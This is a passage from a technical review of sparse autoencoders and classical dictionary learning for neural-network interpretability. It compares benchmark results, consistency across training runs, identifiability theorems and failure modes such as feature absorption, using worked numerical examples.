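| Spurious correlation removal | Train a classifier on biased data, then try to remove the bias by setting a few latents to zero |
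| RAVEL | Change one attribute of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and check that its other attributes stay the same |

DB-KSVD learned dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with k = 20, 40 and 80. On Gemma with 4,096 atoms, it beat the standard ReLU autoencoder on everything except automated interpretability and one of the sparse probing results. It roughly matched the newer autoencoders, except on automated interpretability. The SAEBench autoencoders were trained on 500 million tokens, about 190 times as many as DB-KSVD used.

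However, the smaller Gemma dictionary contained many near-duplicate atoms, especially at low k. Valentin and colleagues suspect that this overlap explains the low interpretability scores. They tried dividing the dictionary into groups and fitting each group to what the earlier groups had left unexplained. They borrowed the idea from Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. Grouping reduced the overlap and improved interpretability and absorption, but slightly worsened loss recovered and spurious correlation removal. The dictionary with 16,384 atoms had less overlap to begin with, and grouping did not improve its interpretability much.

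A further experiment used two image models and computed both methods' codes with matching pursuit, so that only the dictionaries differed. On the larger model at k = 32, DB-KSVD explained 81.7% of the variance and a TopK autoencoder 79.4%. But when a classifier could use only one latent to recognise a class of images, the autoencoder was more accurate (93.2% against 89.3%). The variance comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoder, which was trained with its own encoder rather than with matching pursuit. DB-KSVD also allows negative weights, and about half of its weights were negative, compared with about 5% for the autoencoder.

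Valentin and colleagues argue that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limit for problems of this size. Similar scores are also possible if both methods are far from the true atoms, so telling these cases apart requires data with known atoms.

### Tests with known atoms

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated such data from random dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 atoms, usually with ten active per sample and weights between 0 and 1. Atom 1 occurred only with atoms from the first half of the dictionary in the training data, and only with atoms from the second half in the test data. The task was to tell from a sample's code whether atom 1 had a weight above 0.5.

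The three atoms in the plane show why new combinations are difficult. Suppose the training data contain atom 1 with atom 2, and atom 2 with atom 3, but never atom 1 with atom 3. The inner product of y with (1, 0.577) equals atom 1's weight in samples of atoms 1 and 2, and is never positive in samples of atoms 2 and 3. A linear probe, which is a classifier that applies a cut-off to one such inner product, can therefore detect whether atom 1's weight exceeds 0.5 without any mistakes on the training data. But if atom 1 has weight 0.9 and atom 3 has weight 0.6, the inner product is only 0.3, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the probe gives the wrong answer. With weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe is right on just 62.5% of samples that combine atoms 1 and 3.

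A more powerful encoder does not necessarily solve this. In a similar toy problem, Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an autoencoder's encoder an extra layer of 256 units. The encoder then recovered the codes of pairs seen in training almost perfectly, but it assigned every sample of the new pair to those pairs. As the last section showed, an encoder with a hidden layer can represent the right answer for three atoms, but the training data never covered the part of the plane between atoms 1 and 3. A solver such as FISTA computes each sample's code using only the dictionary, so it doesn't matter which combinations occurred before.

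FISTA with the true dictionary did well at every size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored the codes by their correlation with the true weights, as O'Neill and colleagues did, so a score of 1 means the weights were recovered up to order and scale. Their main results give a correlation of at least 0.95 and an accuracy of about 0.97 on new combinations, but their conclusion gives a minimum correlation of 0.83 without explaining the difference.

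When FISTA used a dictionary learned from the data by alternately updating codes and atoms, the results depended on the dictionary's size. With up to 500 atoms, accuracy on new combinations was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the raw data. The paper's conclusion extends this advantage to 1,000 atoms. At 10,000 atoms, the correlation had dropped to about 0.3 and the linear probe was more accurate. The correlation was about as low for familiar combinations as for new ones, which suggests that the learned atoms were the problem. Autoencoder codes had no consistent advantage over the raw data at any size.

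More data helped the classical method but not the autoencoders. For 100 atoms in 47 dimensions, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 raised the correlation for classical dictionary learning from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 samples, and a JumpReLU autoencoder got worse as the data grew.

The decline at larger sizes may be partly due to a lack of data, because Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the number of samples at 5,000 as the dictionary grew. With 5,000 atoms and ten active per sample, each atom appears about ten times on average. The run with 100 atoms and 100 samples had the same average, and classical dictionary learning reached only 0.5 there. In DB-KSVD's data for Gemma, the average is about 12,800, even at k = 20. The decline therefore doesn't show that classical dictionary learning must fail at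 the sizes used for language models.

### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

To find out which part of the autoencoder fails, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 where it worked. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output changed nothing, as one would expect for a convex problem. With 5,000 atoms, the autoencoders' atoms had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, too low for even a perfect solver to recover the true code. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, not the encoder.

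The paper's own results are more mixed than this. The main comparison used a penalty of λ = 0.1 for FISTA. At λ = 0.5, FISTA raised the correlation for some autoencoder dictionaries with 5,000 atoms from 0.25 to 0.4. According to one part of the appendix, replacing the encoder consistently helped, especially on new combinations. According to another, the encoder is the bottleneck.

The TopK autoencoder is the clearest exception, since with a dictionary of 100 atoms its encoder was the weaker part. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the latents its encoder switched on were correct, and its own codes scored no more than 0.45 in the experiment on sample size. It is unclear whether TopK's atoms stay this good in larger dictionaries, because the advantage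 disappears according to the paper's text, but the similarity stays above 0.9 at all sizes according to a figure caption.

A weak encoder can also make the atoms worse during training, as the last section showed, and replacing it with a solver afterwards cannot undo this. Continuing to train the dictionary with a solver may be more useful. Starting from the TopK dictionary with 100 atoms, classical dictionary learning reached a correlation of 0.94 within five rounds, but took about 50 rounds from a random start.

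### Classifying text with the codes

Researchers can test whether codes are useful even when the atoms are unknown. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 labelled datasets, using either autoencoder latents or the raw activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B as input. One task, for example, was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with the autoencoder classifiers among the candidates and once without, and compared the two picks on separate test data.

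With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder classifier was the best candidate for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. They brought no meaningful gain when data were scarce or the classes unbalanced. They also showed no advantage in a direct comparison with ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

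Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute such failures to the one-pass encoder. They repeated the classification test on eight datasets from SAEBench, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 16,384 atoms. The mean accuracies over three runs were:

- 95.79% for classical dictionary learning with FISTA
- 95.62% for a linear probe on the raw activations
- 94.63% for a TopK autoencoder

Classical dictionary learning beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. Its lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 points on average, and it scored below them on two datasets. On the smaller Pythia-70M, it scored 92.38%, while the autoencoder and the raw activations both scored 92.21%. That difference is about as large as the linear probe's variation between runs. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about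 how a well-trained autoencoder would perform.

None of these datasets holds out combinations of concepts, so the results do not test the explanation based on new combinations. The classifiers could also use all the latents at once, so their accuracy shows how much information the whole code preserves. That can be a lot even if no single atom matches a concept.

### What equal scores can show

A tie on SAEBench would be good evidence about the atoms if dictionaries closer to the true atoms reliably scored higher. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this on artificial activations with 16,384 known atoms in 768 dimensions. Many atoms formed hierarchies, in which an atom could be active only if its parent was. He trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each and scored them on artificial versions of the SAEBench tests. He then compared these scores with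 the average cosine similarity between each autoencoder's atoms and the true ones.

Sparse probing was fairly informative, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the dictionaries should at least partly cover. But when the classifier used 16 latents to detect a single atom, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though their similarity to the true atoms ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Spurious correlation removal was even less reliable. A dictionary of true atoms, with an encoder that returned their exact weights, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because artificial atoms have no meaning in language.

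Random variation also makes small differences hard to interpret. Chanin scored one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. For sparse probing with one latent, he estimates that two scores from single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so two dictionaries of different quality can easily seem equally good.

Better reconstruction doesn't show that a method has learned the true atoms either. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which introduced the artificial activations, found that autoencoders with a matching-pursuit encoder reconstructed the data well without learning the true atoms. Matching pursuit can reduce the error with any atom that overlaps with the residual, whether or not that atom was part of the signal. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed the data poorly, but their atoms were the closest to the true ones.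 DB-KSVD also uses matching pursuit, so its better reconstructions on the image models may have the same cause.

DB-KSVD's near-duplicate atoms are another reason for doubt. Its dictionary scored about as well as the autoencoders on most measures, yet it cannot be close to the true one unless Gemma has many pairs of nearly identical features. The autoencoders' failure to beat raw activations, however, does not prove that their atoms are bad. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features might help a classifier only a little, since a linear probe can already use the activations directly.

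Valentin and colleagues compare the two methods' scores and measure how much the atoms overlap within each dictionary. They don't compare one method's atoms with the other's, which they could do without ground truth. If K-SVD and an autoencoder found different atoms but scored equally, at least one of the dictionaries would be wrong, and the benchmark scores would not be enough to tell which.

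## Whether two training runs find the same atoms

Comparing two dictionaries atom by atom requires no ground truth, whether they come from two runs of one method or from two different methods. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations and change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. If the data determine the atoms up to order and scale, and training finds them, both runs will produce the same atoms. If the runs differ, at least one has missed some of the true atoms. This can happen because several dictionaries fit the data about equally well or because training got stuck at a poor solution, and the test does not show which.

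Agreement proves less, because two runs can contain the same error. If two atoms always occur in a fixed ratio, for example, every run may merge them into one. Runs can also agree because they share something other than the data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a study that found good matches between latents in adjacent layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection used for that study had started from the same seed, so the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

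### Matching atoms and codes

The order of the atoms is arbitrary, so comparing two runs starts with pairing their atoms. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. For atoms of length 1, cosine similarity is the inner product. Suppose run 1 has atoms at 0 and 50 degrees in the plane, and run 2 has atoms at 30 and 90 degrees. Pairing the closest two first, 50 with 30, gives a similarity of 0.94 but leaves 0 paired with 90, for a similarity of zero. The Hungarian algorithm pairs 0 with 30 and 50 with 90, for similarities of 0.87 and 0.77.

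Some researchers then report the mean similarity of the pairs, and others report the share of pairs above a cut-off such as 0.7. To compare codes, they reorder the latents of one run to match the other and run both encoders on the same input. The usual measure is intersection over union, the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. If each run has 40 active latents and 20 of them are active in both, the overlap is 20/60, or 0.33.

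### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched latents between runs twice, once by the decoder's atoms and once by the encoder's rows, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42% of their latents. When the autoencoders had 131,000 latents and were trained on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, two runs shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

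Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

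Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, were more optimistic. Their TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, had a mean similarity of about 0.80 between runs. Unrelated random atoms would score at most about 0.15 at this size. Mean similarity was higher for latents that were active more often, rising from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. Song and colleagues also had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Song and colleagues want researchers to treat consistency as an essential criterion, and the published version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), proposes reporting it alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

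These results conflict less than they seem to. The mean similarity can be 0.80 even when 30% of the latents have no real counterpart, for example if 70% of pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.45. Paulo and Belrose's definition is also stricter because it requires the encoder rows to match. Song and colleagues used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, who found that overlap falls as the number of latents grows. Song and colleagues also took activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and picked the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of autoencoder.

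In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary like Song and colleagues' and a cut-off like Paulo and Belrose's. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2's residual stream and compared only the decoder atoms. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The stricter definition and the different autoencoders therefore probably explain much of the gap, although GPT-2 is also a different model.

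The studies also disagree about which type of autoencoder is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU with an l1 penalty, whose many rarely active latents lowered its mean consistency. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-2.

| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
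|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with l1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU autoencoder was by far the most consistent but reconstructed the activations worst, so consistency alone is a poor basis for choosing an autoencoder. JumpReLU was more consistent than TopK at the same explained variance, though it used more latents. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK is less consistent because its output jumps when one latent displaces another, which may make a loss that already has many local optima harder to minimise.

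### Agreement and recovery

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK autoencoders, but it does not explain the consistency they observed. The argument assumes that the encoder recovers x exactly from Dx for every code x with at most k atoms. Then no two such codes give the same signal, so the spark of D exceeds 2k, and with enough varied samples Hillar and Sommer's theorem makes the dictionary unique. However, a one-layer TopK encoder cannot meet this assumption when m exceeds d and k is at least 2, by the same reasoning that O'Neill and colleagues applied to ReLU encoders.

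Song and colleagues' experiments with known atoms are better evidence. With 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, TopK dictionaries had a similarity of 0.97 to the true atoms and agreed about equally well with each other. With 80 true atoms and 160 latents, similarity to the true atoms was 0.95, but similarity between runs was only 0.77 because each run used its spare latents differently. With 800 true atoms and only 80 latents, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. They therefore treat agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery.

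If two runs make unrelated errors, their similarity to each other understates how well they recovered the true atoms. In high dimensions, two such runs that each have a similarity of c to the true atoms have a similarity of only about c² to each other. But runs can share errors, and then their agreement can overstate recovery. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, generated data from 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, with some atoms far more common than others. Ordinary TopK autoencoders had a similarity of 0.57 to each other but only 0.48 to the true atoms.

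### Latents that do not recur

Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing unstable latents hurt reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones.

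Taken together, however, the unstable atoms of one run lay largely in the same lower-dimensional region as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 atoms in general directions and 20 atoms that all lay in one plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and the uniqueness theorems do not apply. The data can then determine the plane without determining the atoms in it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

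Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights instead of the trained model, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had descriptions that scored well. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal a failure that automated interpretability scores miss.

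### The same atoms with different codes

Two runs can learn identical dictionaries and still produce different codes for the same input. In the three-atom example, one encoder might return (1, 0.5, 0) and another (0.5, 0, −0.5) for the same y, and both would reconstruct it exactly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves a general version. For any k ≥ 2, d ≥ k and m ≥ k + 2, there is a dictionary for which every continuous encoder with at most k active atoms can be replaced by another that gives exactly the same reconstructions with different supports, as long as the reconstructions sometimes use one particular plane.

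The proof builds this dictionary from k perpendicular atoms and two extra atoms in the plane spanned by the last two of these. In that plane, the four atoms could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, or 0.745 times the sum of the other two. If negative weights are allowed, either pair can produce every vector in the plane, so an encoder can use either one without changing the reconstruction.

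The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. All the atoms in this dictionary lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so its spark is at most k + 1, and classical theory does not guarantee unique codes for it either. Measurements are needed to determine whether trained dictionaries have the same defect.

### Checking the restricted isometry property on observed supports

The restricted isometry property rules out this ambiguity, but verifying it requires checking every set of 2k atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* replaces it with an approximate version that covers only the supports that occur. For almost every pair of independent inputs, ‖Dx‖² must lie between (1 − δ)‖x‖² and (1 + δ)‖x‖² for every x whose non-zero entries lie in the union of the two inputs' supports. Any two atoms can appear together in such a union, so no two may be nearly identical, but most larger sets never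 need checking.

The paper's main theorem concerns two autoencoders that both meet this condition with δ below 1 and reconstruct almost every input to within ε. It has three further assumptions:

- For each atom, there are two observed supports that have only that atom in common.
- On each support, the weights fill a region with positive volume in k dimensions, so they vary in every direction.
- The data are bounded, and ε is below a limit that depends on δ, k and how varied the weights are.

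After reordering and sign changes, the two dictionaries then differ by at most a constant times ε, and so do the codes. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's. Each support spans a flat patch, and a small error forces each patch of one autoencoder to lie close to a patch of the other. When two patches share a single atom, they meet along that atom's line, which pairs the atom with one in the other dictionary. The isometry condition then bounds the difference between the codes.

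After the paper was accepted, the researchers formalised the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program, with help from GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original assumption about varied weights was too weak and replaced it with the one above. Lean has checked the bounds on the atoms and codes, but not the step that derives the varied samples from the assumption about volume.

The theorem requires a very small ε. With 40 active atoms and δ = 0.75 (roughly the value for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions), ε must be below about 0.002 for inputs of length 1, even if the weights are as varied as possible. That is a squared error of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, while the paper's autoencoders for Pythia-160M had squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18. The theorem explains why accurate reconstruction and distinct atoms should help, but its guarantee doesn't apply to these models.

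It is also hard to confirm that δ is below 1. The paper instead measures an average, which for atoms of length 1 equals an atom's total squared overlap with the other atoms in S. It uses the 2k strongest latents on a single input in place of real unions. Random atoms would score about 0.10, and the TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M scored 0.18. A low average is a good sign, but δ depends on the worst combination of atoms.

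### What happened when training aimed at agreement

The paper's identifiable sparse autoencoder, iSAE, uses AbsTopK, which allows negative weights. It also adds a small penalty on this average overlap. A second version, iSAE-ME, also has the five-step encoder described earlier. All the autoencoders had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active. The solver column gives the overlap when orthogonal matching pursuit computes the codes from each run's dictionary.

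| Data | Model | Squared error | Similarity of atoms | Code overlap, own encoder | Code overlap, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Random synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Random synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Random synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
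| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

On the synthetic data, allowing negative weights and using a five-step encoder raised the code overlap from 0.113 to 0.997. About half of the true weights were negative, which TopK cannot represent without twice as many atoms, so allowing negative weights made the dictionaries much more alike. With these dictionaries, the one-layer encoder reached an overlap of only 0.487, while a solver reached 0.914. The five-step encoder closed that gap. The penalty made no difference, as one would expect when the true atoms are random and already overlap little. In the harder case where the true atoms were drawn from clusters, iSAE-ME still reached an overlap of 0.873.

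On Pythia-160M, iSAE-ME had the best reconstruction but the lowest code overlap between runs. About 22 of its 40 active latents coincided, compared with about 23 for TopK and 31 for AbsTopK. iSAE-ME also had the lowest overlap on DINOv2, an image model. The penalty made a solver's codes more stable but the encoder's own codes less stable.

Comparing supports counts a latent with a tiny weight as much as one with a large weight. When the weights themselves were compared, TopK was the least stable. Its codes differed between runs by 49% of their average length, compared with 30% for iSAE-ME and 21% for AbsTopK. Many of iSAE-ME's disagreements may therefore involve small weights. According to the paper, the remaining instability probably comes mostly from optimisation, though 4,096 atoms may also be too few for these activations. If the activations are not exact sums of 40 atoms, a more flexible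 encoder may have more ways to reach a low error.

### Restricting the dictionary

Another way to increase agreement between runs is to restrict which atoms they can learn. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal sparse autoencoders, which keep every atom inside the convex hull of the data, so each atom is a weighted average of real activation vectors. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, this makes dictionaries from different runs more similar. Song and colleagues warn that such constraints may sacrifice representational power.

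The constraint can exclude the true atoms. Suppose there are three perpendicular atoms, and each sample contains two of them with weights between 0.5 and 1. The samples lie on three planes, and enough samples determine the atoms. But every average of samples contains at least two atoms, so no vector in the hull has a similarity above 0.94 to a true atom. Every run under the constraint would therefore learn the wrong atoms, perhaps the same wrong ones. The constraint is better suited to data in which each atom sometimes occurs almost alone.

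Wang and colleagues restrict the order of the atoms instead. Reordering is harmless, and matching can undo it, but a fixed order would let researchers compare latents by their position. Their ordered sparse autoencoder minimises

Σ p(ℓ) ‖Y − D_ℓ X_ℓ‖²,

where D_ℓ X_ℓ is the reconstruction from the first ℓ atoms only and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that length. Early atoms count in most of the terms, so the most widely useful atoms should come first. Matryoshka autoencoders use a few values of ℓ, and ordered ones use all of them.

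Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the best solution is the true dictionary in order of frequency, provided that the atoms are unique up to order and scale. The theorem is not true in general. Suppose each sample is one of two atoms with inner product 0.8, and the lengths ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 2 have equal weight. With the true codes, a sample of the rarer atom has an error of 1 at ℓ = 1 and 0 at ℓ = 2, or 0.5 on average. If the encoder represents it as 0.8 times the common atom, the error is 0.36 at both lengths. The ordered loss can therefore be lower for a solution that never uses a rare atom.

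Ordering still worked well on Wang and colleagues' artificial data, raising similarity to the true atoms from 0.48 to 0.81 and similarity between runs from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, runs with ordering agreed more on the order of the atoms than runs of Matryoshka autoencoders did, but their atoms were less similar on average. The early atoms were more consistent and the later ones less so, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

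Gerasimov and colleagues obtained more consistent dictionaries without changing the loss. They pooled the atoms of several runs, removed near-duplicates, started a new autoencoder from the atoms that recurred most often and trained it briefly. This autoencoder explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, but the method requires several training runs. During the brief training, some latents moved back towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

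## Which premises of the recovery theorems fail for network activations

The usual case for sparse autoencoders is short. Dictionary learning recovers the true atoms, a sparse autoencoder does dictionary learning, and so a sparse autoencoder recovers the network's features. This argument needs five premises:

1. Activations are sparse linear sums of atoms plus a little noise.
2. The supports vary enough for the data to determine the atoms.
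3. The autoencoder has the right number of latents, and the right number of them are active on each input.
4. The true dictionary minimises the training loss.
5. Training reaches that minimum.

The uniqueness theorems depend on the first three. The other two connect those theorems to what a training run returns.

### Features that need more than one direction

In the model y = Dx + noise, each feature adds a multiple of one fixed direction. Some features don't fit this description. Engels and colleagues, for example, found the days of the week arranged around a circle in the activations of language models.

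Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1, as the time of day might. An autoencoder that uses one latent at a time needs 32 evenly spaced atoms to keep the squared error below 1% everywhere on the circle. Rotating all 32 by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, so the data do not determine the atoms. A researcher examining the latents one by one would find 32 narrow features instead of one. The equation y = Dx still holds, since any vector in the plane is a weighted sum of two atoms.

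Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, designed latents for such cases. An ordinary latent turns on when y lies on one side of a hyperplane. Theirs compute weighted sums of squared inner products, such as (w₁ᵀy)² + (w₂ᵀy)². If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, this sum is the squared length of y's projection onto the plane they span, whatever the projection's direction within that plane. In the language model Qwen 3.5, one such latent was active on years and another on words related to the United States, with visible clusters inside its three-dimensional region. These examples were hand-picked, but Dooms and colleagues report that multi-dimensional structure is very common and that latents combining several directions lower the reconstruction error. Autoencoders with different assumptions about shape found the same subspace but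 different atoms, as one would expect if the data determine only the subspace. The method loses the sign of y because it reconstructs products of pairs of activation entries, which are the same for y and −y.

Noise is also a problem, because Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem tolerates only a small error on each sample, and the reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. This remainder may contain whole features. Dorrell found that an optimal dictionary can leave a feature in the residual if the feature varies widely while each latent is off. A stronger sparsity penalty lets the dictionary omit more.

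### Parents and children

If an atom occurs only together with another atom, as in the earlier example of elephants and animals, its direction can shift within the plane spanned by the two. The l1 penalty determines which way it shifts.

If a parent (animals) and a child (elephants) have perpendicular atoms and all active weights equal 1, then a sample y with both active is the sum of the two atoms, and its true code has an l1 norm of 2. A wrong dictionary could replace the child's atom with a merged atom, the sum of both divided by √2. This atom alone reconstructs the same sample with a weight of √2, or about 1.41. Samples with only the parent still use the parent's atom with weight 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every sample perfectly, but the wrong one has sparser codes with a lower l1 norm.

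Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and reproduced it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the atom for feature 1 became the sum of the two features, and the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present. The other two features were unaffected.

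Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words because the answers are easy to check. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word *short*. A latent specific to *short* activated instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But its weight was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting this latent to zero strongly reduced the model's tendency to name the right letter, but had no significant effect after they removed the probe's direction from its atom. The model therefore relied on the first-letter direction for *short*, even though the first-letter latent was off.

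Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred autoencoders they tested. It was more frequent in wider or sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only includes cases where the main latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates.

A strict hierarchy, in which the child never occurs without the parent, is the extreme case. If the child sometimes occurs alone, merging the atoms causes reconstruction errors on those samples. For non-negative codes and a small penalty λ, the child's atom then tilts towards the parent's by roughly λ times the ratio of joint to solo occurrences, in radians. With λ = 0.01 and ten joint occurrences for each solo one, the tilt is about 5 degrees, so regular exceptions to a hierarchy can keep the tilt small.

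### Which pairs of atoms can coexist

Dorrell generalised the absorption argument in June 2026 by asking what must be true at any local minimum of l1 dictionary learning with non-negative codes. For two latents i and j, let c be the inner product of their atoms and x̄ⱼ the average weight of latent j over all samples. Among the samples in which latent i is off, let low and high be the smallest and largest weights of latent j. If latent j is off on some samples, a local minimum requires

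1 − high/x̄ⱼ ≤ c ≤ 1 − low/x̄ⱼ.

For independent sparse latents, low is 0 and high is usually more than twice the average, so any c between −1 and 1 satisfies the condition. If i is a parent and j is its child, j is off whenever i is off, so low and high are both 0. The condition then holds only if c is 1, which means the two atoms are identical. A dictionary with different atoms for a parent and its child is therefore never a local minimum.

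This follows from the sliding construction. Adding ε times the parent's atom to the child's atom lowers the parent's weight by ε times the child's weight. Rescaling the new atom to length 1 raises the child's weight by a fraction εc. The l1 norm therefore changes by −ε(1 − c) times the child's weight, which is negative unless c = 1.

Dictionaries avoid such pairs by making latents mutually exclusive. In feature splitting, separate latents for geometry, topology and other subfields replace a broad latent for mathematics. Absorption also makes latents mutually exclusive, but leaves one latent for the mathematics that none of the subfield latents cover.

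Dorrell checked the condition on a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text like its training data. Violations did appear on French and German text, on computer code and on activations from other layers. Because the training objective rules out parent-child pairs among an autoencoder's latents, their absence is not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies.

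Dorrell's analysis also explains a pattern in autoencoders for Gemma 2, where some latents are active on 10 to 50% of tokens and come in pairs with opposite atoms. The pairs disappear when the activation function allows negative weights. When data vary along a single line and the penalty is tiny, the weights measure distance from the decoder bias, so the best bias is the median, which minimises the total distance. If more than half the samples share the lowest value, the median is that value and one latent is enough. Otherwise there are samples on both sides of the median, and the optimum represents the single dense feature with two latents, one for each direction, each active on at most half the samples.

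These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derived them for dictionary learning with ideal codes, not for a one-pass encoder.

### An unknown number of atoms

Most uniqueness theorems assume that the learner knows the dictionary size m. For a language model, the learned features depend on the dictionary's width. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in a small dictionary became separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues found one Gemma latent for words starting with a lowercase *l* and another for an uppercase *L*. They consider this kind of splitting harmless because both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail may be useful.

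*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* allows splitting in its definition of identifiability. It counts a dictionary as identified if the atoms of every alternative dictionary can be divided into groups, one for each true atom, and each group adds up to approximately the direction of its true atom.

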